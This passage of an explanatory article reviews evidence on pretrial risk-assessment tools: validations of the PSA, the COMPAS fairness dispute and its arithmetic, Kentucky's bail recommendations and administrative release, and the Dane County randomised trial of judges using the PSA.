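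Their review also gives reasons to distrust the higher numbers. Small studies, and studies whose authors included a tool's developers, tended to overestimate performance. Of the 16 larger independent studies, 14 had a high risk of bias, partly because they used unsuitable methods of analysis. Only one of the 16 tested COMPAS. The researchers found no eligible validation studies for two of the 11 tools in the review.

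Two recent validations of the PSA roughly match the older results. Severson and colleagues analysed 10,872 felony cases in New Mexico and found AUCs of 0.713 for failure to appear and 0.678 for new arrest. Lovins and Magnuson studied 7,077 people in Multnomah County and found AUCs of 0.633 and 0.658 for the same outcomes. In New Mexico, 90% of people with the lowest score for failure to appear came to court, but so did almost half (48.5%) of those with the highest.

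The violence flag performs much worse, with an AUC of 0.584 in New Mexico and 0.524 in Multnomah County, barely better than chance. In New Mexico, 12.7% of flagged people were arrested for violence, compared with 4.7% of people without the flag. But few people were flagged, so these rates imply that about 70% of those arrested for violence had no flag. A New Orleans judge who followed the grid would move a defendant up a level because of this flag.

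The PSA also predicted poorly for felonies in Multnomah County, with AUCs of 0.587 for failure to appear and 0.592 for new arrest. Lovins and Magnuson suggest this is because felony cases last longer, which gives people more chances to miss a hearing. That can't be the whole explanation, because the tool did better in New Mexico, where all the cases were felonies.

Poor records limit what any validation can establish. Severson and colleagues had to leave out four of the six New Mexico districts they hoped to study because the jail data were unreliable, and some release logs were handwritten or badly scanned. They could not test for racial differences because almost two-thirds of the remaining cases had no record of race. Validations also cover only people judges released, since nobody knows what detained defendants would have done, which researchers call the selective labels problem. If judges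 detain the most worrying defendants at each score, those released will do better than the whole group would have, and the score will look safer than it is.

### The dispute over COMPAS

ProPublica's *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) examined the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. It compared each person's score with their arrests over the next two years. Of the people COMPAS rated likely to reoffend, 61% were arrested again. Only 20% of those it rated likely to commit a violent crime were arrested for one.

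The tool was wrong about Black and white defendants at roughly the same overall rate, but in different ways. Among people who were not arrested again, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been labelled future criminals. White defendants were more likely to be labelled low risk and then reoffend. After the reporters allowed for criminal history, later offending, age and sex, Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher-risk score.

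Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, rejected ProPublica's analysis. Its researchers William Dieterich, Christina Mendoza and Tim Brennan replied in 2016 that a high-risk label meant about the same chance of rearrest for Black and white defendants. They objected that ProPublica had calculated error rates without accounting for the groups' different base rates (the share of each group that was rearrested).

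Soon afterwards, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that such a conflict is unavoidable when base rates differ and prediction is imperfect. The computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan and the economist Sendhil Mullainathan separately proved this too. Chouldechova's proof needs only arithmetic. Suppose a tool labels people in two groups of 1,000 as high or low risk. In both groups, 60% of the people it labels high risk are later arrested (its precision), and it gives that label to 60% of those later arrested (its detection rate). The groups differ only in their base rates, which are 50% in group A and 30% in group B.

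| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Arrested again | 500 | 300 |
| Arrested again and labelled high risk (60% detection) | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone labelled high risk (60% precision) | 500 | 300 |
| Labelled high risk but not arrested again | 200 | 120 |
| Everyone not arrested again | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 200 ÷ 500 = 40% | 120 ÷ 700 ≈ 17% |

Northpointe could correctly say that the label means the same thing in both groups, since 60% of the people with it in each group are arrested again. ProPublica could also correctly say that people in group A who are not arrested again are more than twice as likely to be wrongly labelled as those in group B.

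The general formula follows from the same steps. If *p* is the base rate, *d* the detection rate and *q* the precision, then:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × *d* × (1 − *q*) / *q*

When *d* and *q* are the same for both groups, only the first term can differ. It is 1 for group A and about 0.43 for group B, so the false positive rates must differ in the same proportion. The rates can be equal only if the base rates are equal, if the tool produces no false positives (*q* = 1), or if it flags no one who is later arrested (*d* = 0).

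Suppose a legislature requires equal false positive rates, so that group A's must also be 17%. If precision stays at 60%, the tool can identify only 129 of the 500 people in group A who will be arrested, instead of 300. If it still identifies 300, precision in group A has to rise to 78%. That would require a better forecast for group A, and a judge would then need to know a defendant's group to know what "high risk" meant.

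The false positive rate should matter most to a defendant who would stay out of trouble, while the label's precision should matter most to a judge who sees it. The theorem does not determine which measure should take priority.

The formula also does not show that COMPAS was fair. It takes the base rates as given, but those are rates of arrest. Heavier policing of group A could make arrest a less accurate measure of actual offending in that group, even though the recorded precision was equal across groups.

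Much of the wider debate depends on data from this one county. Atkinson and Casagrande (2026), in *Efficiency vs. Equity*, reviewed 56 studies and found that 79% concluded that AI and machine learning can or do contribute to bias in risk assessment, but they warn that this result relies heavily on the Broward data. Desmarais and colleagues found that pretrial tools usually predicted about equally well across racial groups, though three comparisons showed notably worse prediction for defendants of colour. In Multnomah County, the PSA's AUC for new arrest was 0.627 for Black defendants, 0.646 for white defendants and 0.677 for Hispanic defendants. These similar figures don't resolve the kind of dispute ProPublica started, because AUC summarises performance across all possible cut-offs and doesn't show the false positive rate at the one a court uses.

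### Who makes the trade-off

A binding rule would apply one trade-off to everyone. If the law required judges to detain everyone the invented tool labels high risk, 40% of the people in group A who would have stayed out of trouble would go to jail, compared with 17% in group B. The advantage is that legislators could see these figures in advance, argue about them and move the cut-off. But the rule would treat everyone on the same side of the cut-off alike, so a defendant like Owen could not get an exception by explaining that he had been in hospital.

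A judge using an advisory tool can make a different trade-off in each case. She might accept more risk for a defendant who would lose his job if jailed, and less for one accused of threatening a witness. But the formula still applies, because it covers any way of sorting people into two categories, including her own predictions. If two groups have different base rates, her errors will also fall unequally on them by one measure or another.

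A judge can add information the tool lacks. If she learns why Owen missed his hearing and so predicts his behaviour better, she can avoid a false positive without missing anyone dangerous. If she overrides the tool because she is tired or dislikes his manner, she only changes who suffers from the errors. Her record is also harder to check than the tool's. Courts don't publish false positive rates for individual judges, and they couldn't calculate them from case records alone because they don't know which detained people would have stayed out of trouble.

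## Kentucky: what recommendations did to bail decisions

Kentucky's judges had risk levels for years before they had recommendations. Most places introduce the two together, so researchers can't tell which one changed judges' behaviour. In June 2011, a Kentucky law added recommendations to the risk levels without changing the formula used to calculate those levels, which makes the state an unusually good place to measure the effect of recommendations alone. Kentucky later began releasing some defendants without asking a judge.

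### The telephone call

Kentucky judges usually set bail by telephone, a practice that began in 1976 because people in sparsely populated parts of the state would have to travel a long way to a hearing. After an arrest, an officer from the state's pretrial services agency interviews the defendant, calculates a risk score and calls a judge within 24 hours of booking. Albright listened to eight sample calls from the agency's website. On these calls, officers gave the defendant's name and age, the risk information, the charges and a description of the incident that quoted the police report. Judges decide within a few minutes. The defendant is not on the line, and no prosecutor has reviewed the charges.

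Money bail also works differently in Kentucky because the state bans commercial bail bonds. In most states, defendants who can't afford their bail can pay a company to post it, but in Kentucky they have to find the money themselves or get it from someone they know. If nobody has posted bail after 24 hours, the officer tells the court, and the judge can change the order.

From March 2011 to June 2013, the risk score came from the same version of the Kentucky Pretrial Risk Assessment, a checklist of 12 yes-or-no questions. The agency had built it in-house from its own records.

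| Question | Points |
|---|---|
| Verified local address, and a year's residence in the area | 2 if no |
| Verified means of support | 1 if no |
| Current charge is a class A, B or C felony | 1 if yes |
| New offence while another case is pending | 7 if yes |
| Active warrant for failure to appear, or an earlier failure to appear for a felony or misdemeanour | 2 if yes |
| Earlier failure to appear for a criminal traffic violation | 1 if yes |
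| Prior misdemeanour conviction | 2 if yes |
| Prior felony conviction | 1 if yes |
| Prior conviction for violent crime | 1 if yes |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 if yes |
| Prior conviction for felony escape | 3 if yes |
| On probation or parole for a felony | 1 if yes |

A total of 0 to 5 points is low risk, 6 to 13 is moderate and 14 to 24 is high. The officer tells the judge only the level over the telephone, so the judge can't tell a total of 6 from a total of 13.

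Owen, the invented defendant, would get 7 points for his pending charge, 2 for his old theft conviction and 2 for his missed hearing, if the court recorded it as a failure to appear for a misdemeanour. His total of 11 would make him moderate risk. If the officer could verify neither his address nor his means of support, he would have 14 points and be high risk. An address counted as verified only if at least five people, whom the officer reached through the defendant's phone, confirmed it.

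### House Bill 463 and its cut-off

Kentucky's House Bill 463 (HB 463) made release without money bail ("lenient bail") the default for defendants at low or moderate risk. It took effect on June 8, 2011, after a decade of sharp growth in the state's incarcerated population. Judges could still override the default with a few words, and the law included no recommendation for high-risk defendants.

By setting the cut-off at 14, the legislature decided that far more people should leave jail without paying. About 90% of cases scored below 14 and so qualified for a recommendation of lenient bail, but judges had granted it in only 32% of cases before the law. Albright calculates that a recommendation meant to match existing practice would have applied only to scores below 4. A cut-off of 2 would have meant recommending lenient bail less often than judges were already granting it.

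### Two explanations for why advice might matter

Albright gives two explanations for how a recommendation could change a judge's decision, and they predict different results in Kentucky. One is that a recommendation matters only because it gives the judge information about the defendant's risk, and the other is that it also makes a mistake less damaging to the judge.

The model behind both treats the judge as someone who wants to avoid blame. Let *m* be the chance, as the judge sees it, that the defendant will commit misconduct on lenient bail, and let *M* be the damage to the judge's reputation if that happens. Let *j* be the chance that money bail will keep the defendant in jail, and *J* the cost to the judge of jailing someone. Lenient bail then has an expected cost of *m* × *M*, and money bail has an expected cost of *j* × *J*. The judge sets money bail when it is the cheaper of the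 two:

*j* × *J* < *m* × *M*, which is the same as *J* / *M* < *m* / *j*

Under the first explanation, the recommendation can only work by changing *m*. But it shows only that the defendant's risk level is low or moderate, which is information the judge already had. So *m* stays the same, and HB 463 should have had no effect.

On the second, a judge who follows the recommendation can pass some of the blame for a bad outcome to the legislature. The penalty for a mistake falls from *M* to *M*ᴿ, so *J* / *M*ᴿ is larger than *J* / *M*, and fewer defendants meet the condition for money bail. The use of lenient bail should rise at low and moderate risk and stay the same at high risk.

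As a hypothetical example, suppose *m* is 20%, *j* is 50%, *J* is 1 and *M* is 4. The judge's expected loss is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 from lenient bail and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 from money bail, so the judge sets money bail. If the recommendation halves *M* to 2 without changing the judge's opinion of the defendant, the expected loss from lenient bail falls to 0.4 and the judge chooses lenient bail instead.

Albright offers some anecdotes in support. Court observers in New York City heard judges say that they released people only "because the law forced them to". In Milwaukee, the district attorney faced calls for removal after a man out on low bail committed a lethal crime, partly because the bail did not fit the defendant's risk assessment. The Milwaukee case also shows that the model oversimplifies by assuming that nobody blames an official for misconduct by a defendant who received money bail. People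 there blamed the district attorney because they thought the amount was too low.

### What happened to bail orders

The April 2025 version of Albright's paper covers about 131,000 first bail decisions made by district judges between March 18, 2011 and June 30, 2013. HB 463 also required police to issue citations instead of making arrests for many misdemeanours, which could have changed the mix of people in jail, so Albright excluded those offences from the data both before and after the law. The data's main weakness is that it covers less than three months before the law.

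Her first method, differences-in-differences, uses high-risk defendants as a comparison group because they never got a recommendation. If something else had made judges more lenient in the summer of 2011, it should have affected both groups. She removes any such effect by subtracting the change for high-risk defendants from the change for low- and moderate-risk defendants.

By this measure, the law raised the rate of lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants by 15 percentage points, or about half, from a base of 31%. (The 15-point figure is from the paper's text. The estimates in its table, based on 142,466 cases, are 16 to 17 points.) Lenient bail became more common at every score from 0 to 13. The rate rose by 14.8 percentage points from a base of 60% for defendants with a score of 0, and by 10.1 points from a base of 18% for those with a score of 13.

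These are large effects for advice that a judge could dismiss in two words. Judges still rejected it in more than half of the cases where it applied, since a 15-point increase from 31% brings the agreement rate to only 46%. An observer who looked only at that rate might have concluded that Kentucky's judges were ignoring the recommendation.

### The jump at the cut-off

Many of these defendants were far from high risk, so Albright also looks at cases close to the cut-off. Totals of 13 and 14 represent almost the same risk, but after June 2011 only defendants with 13 got the recommendation. In that period, being just below the cut-off rather than just above it raised the chance of lenient bail by 12.7 percentage points.

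The recommendation explains only part of the 12.7-point jump. Judges see a score of 13 labelled "moderate" and a 14 labelled "high", and the label alone may affect their decisions. Defendants just above the cut-off are also more likely to have a prior felony conviction (about 60% do, compared with 40% just below). Both differences existed before the law, when the jump at the same cut-off was 6.5 points. Subtracting that from 12.7 leaves 6.2 points for the recommendation. Only 16% of defendants with a score of 14 got lenient bail, so 6.2 points is an increase of about 40% over that rate.

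However, HB 463 made officers report the risk level in every call, and perhaps some judges had not been using it before. For those judges, part of the 6.2 points could come from hearing for the first time that a defendant was "moderate" rather than "high" risk.

To estimate how often judges used the risk label before the law, Albright uses the other cut-off, between low and moderate risk. The label changes there too, but the recommendation does not, since both levels qualify for lenient bail. The jump at that cut-off was 7.9 points before the law and 9.9 points after it. If the label has the same effect on any judge who hears it, judges must have been using it in about 80% of cases before the law (7.9 ÷ 9.9).

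Let *R* be the effect of the recommendation, *L* the effect of the label at the upper cut-off and *F* the effect of the difference in felony convictions, all in percentage points.

- Before the law: 0.8*L* + *F* = 6.5
- After the law: *R* + *L* + *F* = 12.7

Subtracting the first line from the second gives *R* = 6.2 − 0.2*L*. *L* is unknown, but if a felony record makes judges stricter or has no effect, *F* can't be below zero, so *L* can be at most 6.5 ÷ 0.8, or about 8.1. As *L* rises from zero to 8.1, *R* falls from 6.2 to 4.6. Compared with the base of 16%, that is an increase in lenient bail of roughly 30% to 40% for marginal cases, which is the paper's main result.

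The range is too narrow because it reflects only the uncertainty about *L*. It leaves out the sampling error in the jumps, which is considerable for the short period before the law. It also relies on the assumption that judges used the labels equally often at both cut-offs.

A simpler check supports the result. About 7% of cases involved a misdemeanour charge against someone with no risk factors. A judge should learn almost nothing new from hearing that such a defendant is "low risk". Yet the recommendation raised the rate of lenient bail for these defendants by about 15 percentage points, from 66%.

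Other accounts give different numbers because Albright has revised the estimates. In slides for an earlier version, Albright reported jumps of 13.7 points after the law and 6.1 before it, and an increase of about 50% for marginal cases. The 50% figure also appears in the March 2024 version and in *Who decides?* (McKay 2025), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, where Albright works. The April 2025 version keeps 50% only as the uncorrected estimate for all low- and moderate-risk defendants.

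### What the numbers can't say about motive

If these estimates are right, the simple version of the first explanation is wrong, because judges changed their decisions without getting a new prediction. This doesn't show that they were avoiding blame.

The recommendation may have carried information about risk after all. Kentucky's levels only rank defendants and don't give probabilities, so a judge who had always taken "moderate" to mean fairly dangerous might have inferred from the new law that most moderate-risk people could safely go home. The judge's forecast would then have changed, as in the first explanation. This is harder to believe for misdemeanour defendants with no risk factors, whom judges must already have considered safe.

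Even in those cases, judges may have had motives other than avoiding blame. They may have felt a duty to respect the legislature's wishes, or come to agree that money bail is unfair to poor people. Some may have disliked having to give a reason. Each of these motives would produce the same rise in lenient bail below the cut-off and no change above it. Albright's court records don't show what the officer and the judge discussed on each call or what the judge was thinking.

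The April 2025 paper cautiously calls the results "consistent with" a change in incentives. In McKay's article, Albright says more definitely that "the new recommendation changed judges' incentives". The wording is broader in an undated abstract on the bank's website, where algorithms can work "through preferences as well as predictions". This broader reading seems the safest because it allows that judges may have acted from a sense of duty or changed their minds, as well as feared blame.

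Under all of these interpretations except the one about inferred risk, the recommendation changed judges' decisions without improving their forecasts. Such advice does more than inform a judge, even when the judge is free to reject it.

### Why so few more people left jail

Before Albright, the legal scholar Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) measured how many people got out of jail under the same law and found a much less impressive result. According to a summary from the American Constitution Society (2018), the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose from 63% to 67%. It would have risen to 100% if judges had followed every recommendation.

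The two results are compatible because a defendant with money bail can still get out by paying it. On Albright's figures, 31 of every 100 low- and moderate-risk defendants had lenient bail before the law took effect and could leave at once. On Stevenson's, 63 got out in total, so about 32 of the 69 without lenient bail must have left after a money bail order, mostly by paying. The remaining 37 stayed in jail.

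Suppose the law moves 15 of those 69 people from money bail to lenient bail. If they are typical of the group, about seven would have paid and left anyway, so a 15-point change in bail orders raises the release rate by only 8 points. Stevenson's figure is only half of that, which suggests that judges mostly dropped money bail for people who could have paid it. The calculation is rough because the two studies use different samples and methods. Albright also counts only the first bail decision, and some people whose money bail kept them in jail would have had it lowered a day later.

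For defendants who can't pay, the bail order determines whether they are jailed before trial. McKay describes a man arrested in Fayette County in 2018 on drug, gun and traffic charges. The judge set bail at $7,500, which the man did not have, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

The Intercept (2020) reports Stevenson's finding that the law's effect faded as judges gradually returned to their old habits, with more than half of the initial effect gone by early 2016. Judges faced no penalty for ignoring the scores. Albright's data stop in June 2013, so the 15 points describe roughly the first two years of the law and may not hold for later ones. In July 2013 the state also replaced its checklist with the PSA, which makes the decline harder to interpret.

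The decline is hard to explain if judges had become more lenient because they could blame the law for their decisions. They could still blame it in 2016, so they should have remained lenient. Perhaps they found that the law did not protect them much from criticism when a released defendant made the news. The early leniency may also have come from the attention and training that surround any new law, an effect that then wore off.

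### Different judges, different counties

Judges also varied widely in how they responded to the recommendations. According to the American Constitution Society's summary, the median judge overruled them about two thirds of the time. A decade after the law, the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights (2021) found that similar defendants still received widely different release conditions in different parts of Kentucky. It wrote of the PSA that "judicial discretion has limited its effectiveness". The Kentucky Center for Economic Policy's *Disparate Justice* also found large differences between counties, and reported that nearly 60% of cases in the state were subject to money bail.

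These differences had racial consequences. Albright first compared Black and white defendants with the same risk level in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), which Albright (2025) now lists as "resting" in a CV. The March 2024 version of the later paper on recommendations gives detailed results, but the April 2025 version omits the subject.

In the March 2024 version, Albright finds that before HB 463, judges gave lenient bail at similar rates to Black and white defendants at low or moderate risk. The recommendation raised the rate by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants and 9.4 points for Black defendants. After the law, among defendants with scores low enough for the recommendation to apply, white defendants were more likely to get lenient bail than Black defendants with the same score. There was no consistent gap above the cut-off, where judges got no recommendation.

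Most of the gap between white and Black defendants arose because judges who saw more Black defendants responded less to the recommendation in general, not because individual judges followed it for white defendants and rejected it for Black ones. In over half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than 5% of defendants are Black, while in a handful the share is above 30%. For each 10-point increase in the Black share of a judge's defendants, the judge's response was about 4 points weaker. When Albright allowed for each judge's own response to the law, the racial difference shrank by 75% and was no longer statistically significant. Stevenson had similarly found no change in racial disparities once she allowed for different trends in different courts.

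Albright suggests that a recommendation may give judges less political cover in racially mixed counties. Other explanations are possible, because those counties could also differ in size, crime or how competitive judges' re-election races are. The statewide recommendation led to unequal treatment, since two defendants with the same score could get different orders if police had arrested them in different counties.

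The figures below, from the slides, compare judges' decisions after HB 463 with a rule that would have set lenient bail for everyone at low or moderate risk and for nobody at high risk.

| Share receiving lenient bail | White defendants | Black defendants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the rule had decided | 94.8% | 91.5% | 3.3 points |
| As judges decided | 46% | 36.7% | 9.3 points |

The gap between Black and white defendants under the rule is about a third of the actual gap. A gap remains because Black defendants in Kentucky had higher scores on average, mainly due to more recorded failures to appear and more felony and violent convictions. The rule would also have roughly doubled the use of lenient bail for white defendants and more than doubled it for Black defendants, so a legislature could not have had the rule's smaller gap without accepting these increases.

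### Release without a judge

Kentucky eventually adopted a binding rule for a much narrower group of defendants. Under a programme called administrative release, eligible defendants go home on recognizance without a judge taking part in the decision. *No Money Bail, No Problems?* (Albright, 2025) traces the programme's history. A few counties piloted it in September 2013, and the state's Supreme Court standardised the rules in November 2015. About 80 of the 120 counties joined during 2016, and the programme became mandatory statewide in January 2017.

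A defendant has to meet three conditions under the 2017 rules:

- The case began with an ordinary arrest, and not, for example, with a warrant for missing court or an arrest for breaking release conditions.
- Every charge is on a list of non-violent, non-sexual misdemeanours, such as shoplifting, disorderly conduct or driving on a suspended licence.
- The PSA's scores for failure to appear and new arrest add up to less than 8.

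The list of charges excludes the most cases, since only about 34% involve eligible charges. About 68% begin with an ordinary arrest, and 75% have a low enough score. About 21% meet all three conditions.

Owen would not qualify, even if his charge were on the list, because his two scores of 4 add up to 8. Without the missed hearing, each score would be 3 and he could go home. His case would instead go to a judge as usual, and there is some chance the judge would hear about the hospital. The rule replaces the judge only when it releases someone, so its mistakes can free a person who then misses court but can't put anyone in jail.

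Albright compared eligible and ineligible defendants in 99 counties before and after the programme began. The results for eligible defendants were as follows.

| Outcome | Before | Effect of the programme |
|---|---|---|
| Release on recognizance | 19.8% | Up 50.5 points |
| Money bail | 32.9% | Down 20.6 points |
| Release within a day of booking | 76.6% | Up 13.7 points |
| Average time in jail | 48.9 hours | Down about 42% |
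| Failure to appear | 10.7% | Up 3.3 points |
| Arrest for a new offence before the case ended | 8.4% | Up 0.7 points, which could be chance |

The recognizance rate rose but didn't reach 100%, mainly because court records don't identify eligible defendants perfectly. In the counties that joined in January 2017, when the procedures were more settled, the rate rose from 20% to 90%.

The programme's 50 points and HB 463's 15 measure different outcomes, so they don't show that a rule is three times as powerful as advice. The programme's figure counts release on recognizance, which excludes unsecured bonds, while the study of HB 463 counts those bonds as lenient bail. Much of the 50 points came from people who would have had an unsecured bond anyway. The defendants also differed, since HB 463 covered people with pending charges and felony records.

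A fairer comparison uses the misdemeanour defendants with no risk factors from the earlier study. About 34% of them faced money bail before HB 463, close to the 33% of eligible defendants who faced it before administrative release. The recommendation cut the first share by a little over 40%, and the rule cut the second by 63%. The groups and years still don't match, but in easy cases the rule seems to have reduced money bail by perhaps half as much again as the recommendation did. The rule's effect also grew over its first year as counties got used to running it, while the effect of HB 463 eventually faded.

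Albright estimates that the people newly released on recognizance when the programme replaced the judge were about twice as likely to miss court as those whom judges would have released that way anyway. Judges had evidently been able to identify some of the safer defendants, and the rule made no use of that ability. But they had also imposed stricter conditions very broadly. Of the people whom the programme spared those conditions, only 6.5% missed court as a result.

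Overall, defendants spent 26 fewer days in jail for each additional missed hearing. Part of the reduction came from releasing people without calling the judge, which got them out sooner even when the judge would not have required money bail. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed hearing is compared with nearly four weeks of jail, spread across people who have not been convicted. For charges like shoplifting and driving on a suspended licence, it seems worthwhile.

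The programme's scope has continued to change. It has also been optional for many low-level felonies, according to the Kentucky Center for Economic Policy. On April 14, 2020, the state's Supreme Court extended it to more defendants by emergency order because of the COVID-19 pandemic, not because of any new estimate of how likely those defendants were to miss court or reoffend.

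## A randomised trial of judge alone, judge with tool and tool alone

The Kentucky studies show how far a recommendation or a rule can change bail orders, but they provide little evidence on whether judges who use a tool make fewer mistakes. Dane County, Wisconsin, which includes Madison, ran a randomised trial of the PSA from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Researchers have used the trial's data to compare bail decisions made by the judge alone, the judge with the PSA, and the PSA alone.

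### How the trial worked

The trial covered the first hearing for people still in jail after an arrest. Greiner, Halen and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF System*, describe hearings of three to seven minutes, with 20 to 40 defendants in an afternoon. The defendant, a prosecutor and a public defender were in the room with the judge, whom the county calls a commissioner. The judge read the charges and a police officer's sworn account of the incident, and the public defender mentioned any local job, home or family.

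Court staff calculated the PSA for every eligible defendant. If the case number was even, they gave the judge and both lawyers a printout with the scores, the recommendation and the facts behind them. If it was odd, they gave out nothing. A clerk assigned the numbers in sequence, so prosecutors could not choose which group a case went into.

The judge's main choice was between a signature bond and money bail. Wisconsin law also allows detention without bail, but the procedure is so burdensome that the researchers found no record of anyone trying to use it. A judge who wanted to keep someone in jail had to set money bail and expect the person to be unable to pay. The trial's analysts therefore treat money bail as the harsh option, although it is an imperfect measure of detention. Some people paid and left, and some with signature bonds stayed in jail because another authority, such as immigration,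 had asked the jail to hold them.

One commissioner, Jason Hanson, heard the vast majority of the cases, so the trial was close to an experiment on a single judge. Hanson called the PSA "the best tool I have". He looked first at the score for failure to appear and at any recent missed hearings, then at whether the defendant had a pending case, which the prosecutor did not always know. He paid less attention to the recommendation because he doubted that it rested on evidence. Another judge might have used the same printout differently.

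Two features of the trial complicate the comparison. Hanson believed that, as he got used to the PSA, he could partly guess the scores in cases without a printout. If he was right, the two groups became more alike and the measured effect of the PSA is too small. The printout also affected pretrial supervision. When the judge ordered supervision, the agency generally used the PSA's recommended level in the even-numbered cases and its own judgment in the others. This difference could violate the later analyses' assumption that the PSA could change a defendant's behaviour only through the bail order.

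### What changed when the judge saw the PSA

Imai and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases from the trial's first 12 months. They used only each person's first hearing and followed each case for 12 months. The percentages below come from their counts.

| | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Smaller money bail (up to about $1,000) | 14.0% | 13.7% |
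| Larger money bail | 11.2% | 11.9% |
| Failure to appear | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| New arrest | 28.0% | 27.3% |
| New violent arrest | 5.2% | 6.3% |

The two columns are nearly identical, but the judge did respond to the PSA. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, which uses a slightly updated version of the same data, reports that his decisions agreed with the PSA's recommendation in 69.9% of cases when he had not seen it and 75.5% when he had. The 5.6-point difference has a standard error of 2.0 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. When the PSA recommended money bail, the judge set it in 43% of cases without the printout and 52% with it. When it recommended a signature bond, his use of money bail fell from 15% to 11%. These shifts cancelled out, so the share of signature bonds hardly changed.

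Much of this agreement could be due to chance. The PSA recommended money bail in about 36% of cases and the judge set it in 25%. A judge who set money bail for a random 25% of defendants would have matched the recommendation about 57% of the time.

Imai and colleagues also found suggestive differences by sex. With the PSA, the share of women who got a signature bond rose from 79% to 84%, while the share of men fell from 74% to 72%. Only 400 of the defendants were women, so this could easily be noise. The researchers found no substantial effect on racial differences. In a stronger result from the same period, Greiner and colleagues found that the type and amount of bail varied less in cases with a printout. One man made most of the decisions, so the PSA seems to have made him more consistent from case to case.

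*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial's final results, which cover all 30 months of cases with two years of follow-up. Decisions again shifted modestly towards the recommendations. Among defendants with a score of 5 for new arrest, for example, the share with a signature bond fell from 58% to 45%, with most of the difference made up by money bail of $500 or less. There was no significant difference in new arrests (28% of defendants in the PSA group and 27% of the others), missed hearings, violent arrests, days in jail or measures of racial fairness. Hanson had told a researcher in 2019 that he would be "astonished" by a result like this.

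Danser and colleagues offer two explanations and call both guesses. The first is that the PSA predicted poorly in Dane County, where people with high scores for failure to appear missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. The second is that bail hardly affects behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would commit misconduct on a signature bond but not on money bail, and that the other 95% would behave the same on either.

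If the second explanation is right, the trial had little chance of finding a change in misconduct. Suppose the PSA leads a judge to move 13 of every 100 defendants from signature bonds to money bail, as happened at a score of 5. If bail changes the behaviour of 5% of those 13, the move prevents misconduct by fewer than one person in 100. The lack of any effect on new arrests is therefore weak evidence of how well either the PSA or the judge predicted them.

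The effect on bail orders might also be larger elsewhere, because Dane County's judge was already giving signature bonds to three-quarters of defendants. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues write in *Supporting Information for Does AI help humans make better decisions?* that a simple points scheme and telephone reminders raised the share of defendants released on recognizance from 14% to 60% in the Manhattan Bail Project of the 1960s. They also cite two before-and-after studies of reforms that included the PSA, in which the share released on recognizance rose by 20 and 11 percentage points. Those reforms changed other things at the same time, so the PSA may account for only part of the increases.

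Dane County ended randomisation before the trial's results were available. From January 3, 2020, staff were to print the PSA for every eligible defendant in custody (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*).

### What counts as a correct decision

The second analysis, *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, examines how often each way of deciding leads to a wrong decision. Its definition of "wrong" is based on what each defendant would do if released on a signature bond.

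Let *Y* be 1 if the defendant would have a new arrest after getting a signature bond, and 0 if not. Let *D* be 1 if the decision is money bail, and 0 if it is a signature bond. There are four possibilities:

| | Signature bond (*D* = 0) | Money bail (*D* = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Would have a new arrest (*Y* = 1) | False negative | True positive |
| Would not (*Y* = 0) | True negative | False positive |

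A false positive here is a needless money bail order. The researchers measure both errors as shares of all cases:

- *FN* = Pr(*Y* = 1, *D* = 0)
- *FP* = Pr(*Y* = 0, *D* = 1)

*FP* is smaller than the false positive rate used earlier, which divides the same errors by only the people who would stay out of trouble. The misclassification rate is *FN* + *FP*. People may think one error worse than the other, so the researchers also use a weighted version:

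loss = *FN* + *c* × *FP*

The weight *c* is how bad a false positive is relative to a false negative. If *c* is 2, one needless money bail order is as bad as two signature bonds that end in new arrests.

The researchers acknowledge that their definition considers only what defendants would do on a signature bond. It therefore counts money bail as correct for anyone who would be arrested again on one, even if money bail would not have prevented the arrest. If money bail changes the behaviour of only 5% of defendants, most of these "correct" orders achieve nothing.

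### The judge with and without the PSA

The researchers can't count false positives directly because of the selective labels problem. But they only need the difference in false positives between the two groups, and randomisation lets them estimate it.

Because the groups are alike on average, the same share of each would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. Each of those people is either a true negative or a false positive. So if true negatives are one percentage point more common in one group, false positives must be one point less common there. True negatives and false negatives are both observable, because those defendants got signature bonds.

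Without the PSA, 22.4% of all defendants in Imai and colleagues' table got a signature bond and had a new arrest, and 52.4% got one and had no new arrest. With the PSA, the figures were 21.3% and 53.1%. False negatives therefore fell by about 1.1 points and false positives by about 0.7, which lowered the misclassification rate by just under two points.

That improvement could easily be due to chance. Ben-Michael and colleagues put the standard error at 3.6 points, so the data are compatible with anything from an improvement of about nine points to a worsening of about five. The published analysis, which used updated data and statistical adjustments, also found no significant change in either kind of error, overall or by race or sex.

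The finding of no significant change in the misclassification rate makes a very large benefit unlikely, but it can't exclude a gain of five percentage points, or one more correct decision in every 20 hearings. Many courts would welcome that gain at so little expense. Ben-Michael and colleagues calculate that a trial with 2,000 cases would have an 82% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in the rate but only a 30% chance of detecting a five-point one. Their analysis also uses only about 40% of the trial's cases, and they present it as an illustration of their method rather than a definitive evaluation of the PSA.

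### If the PSA had decided alone

The PSA didn't decide any case in the trial, but staff calculated its recommendation in all of them. The researchers can therefore work out a range for how its errors would compare with the judge's if courts had followed its recommendations.

Take the 943 cases in which the judge had no printout. In 659 of them his decision matched the recommendation, so he and the PSA were right or wrong together and these cases cancel out. The comparison depends on the other 284:

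- In 195 cases the PSA recommended money bail and the judge gave a signature bond. These defendants' behaviour on a signature bond is known.
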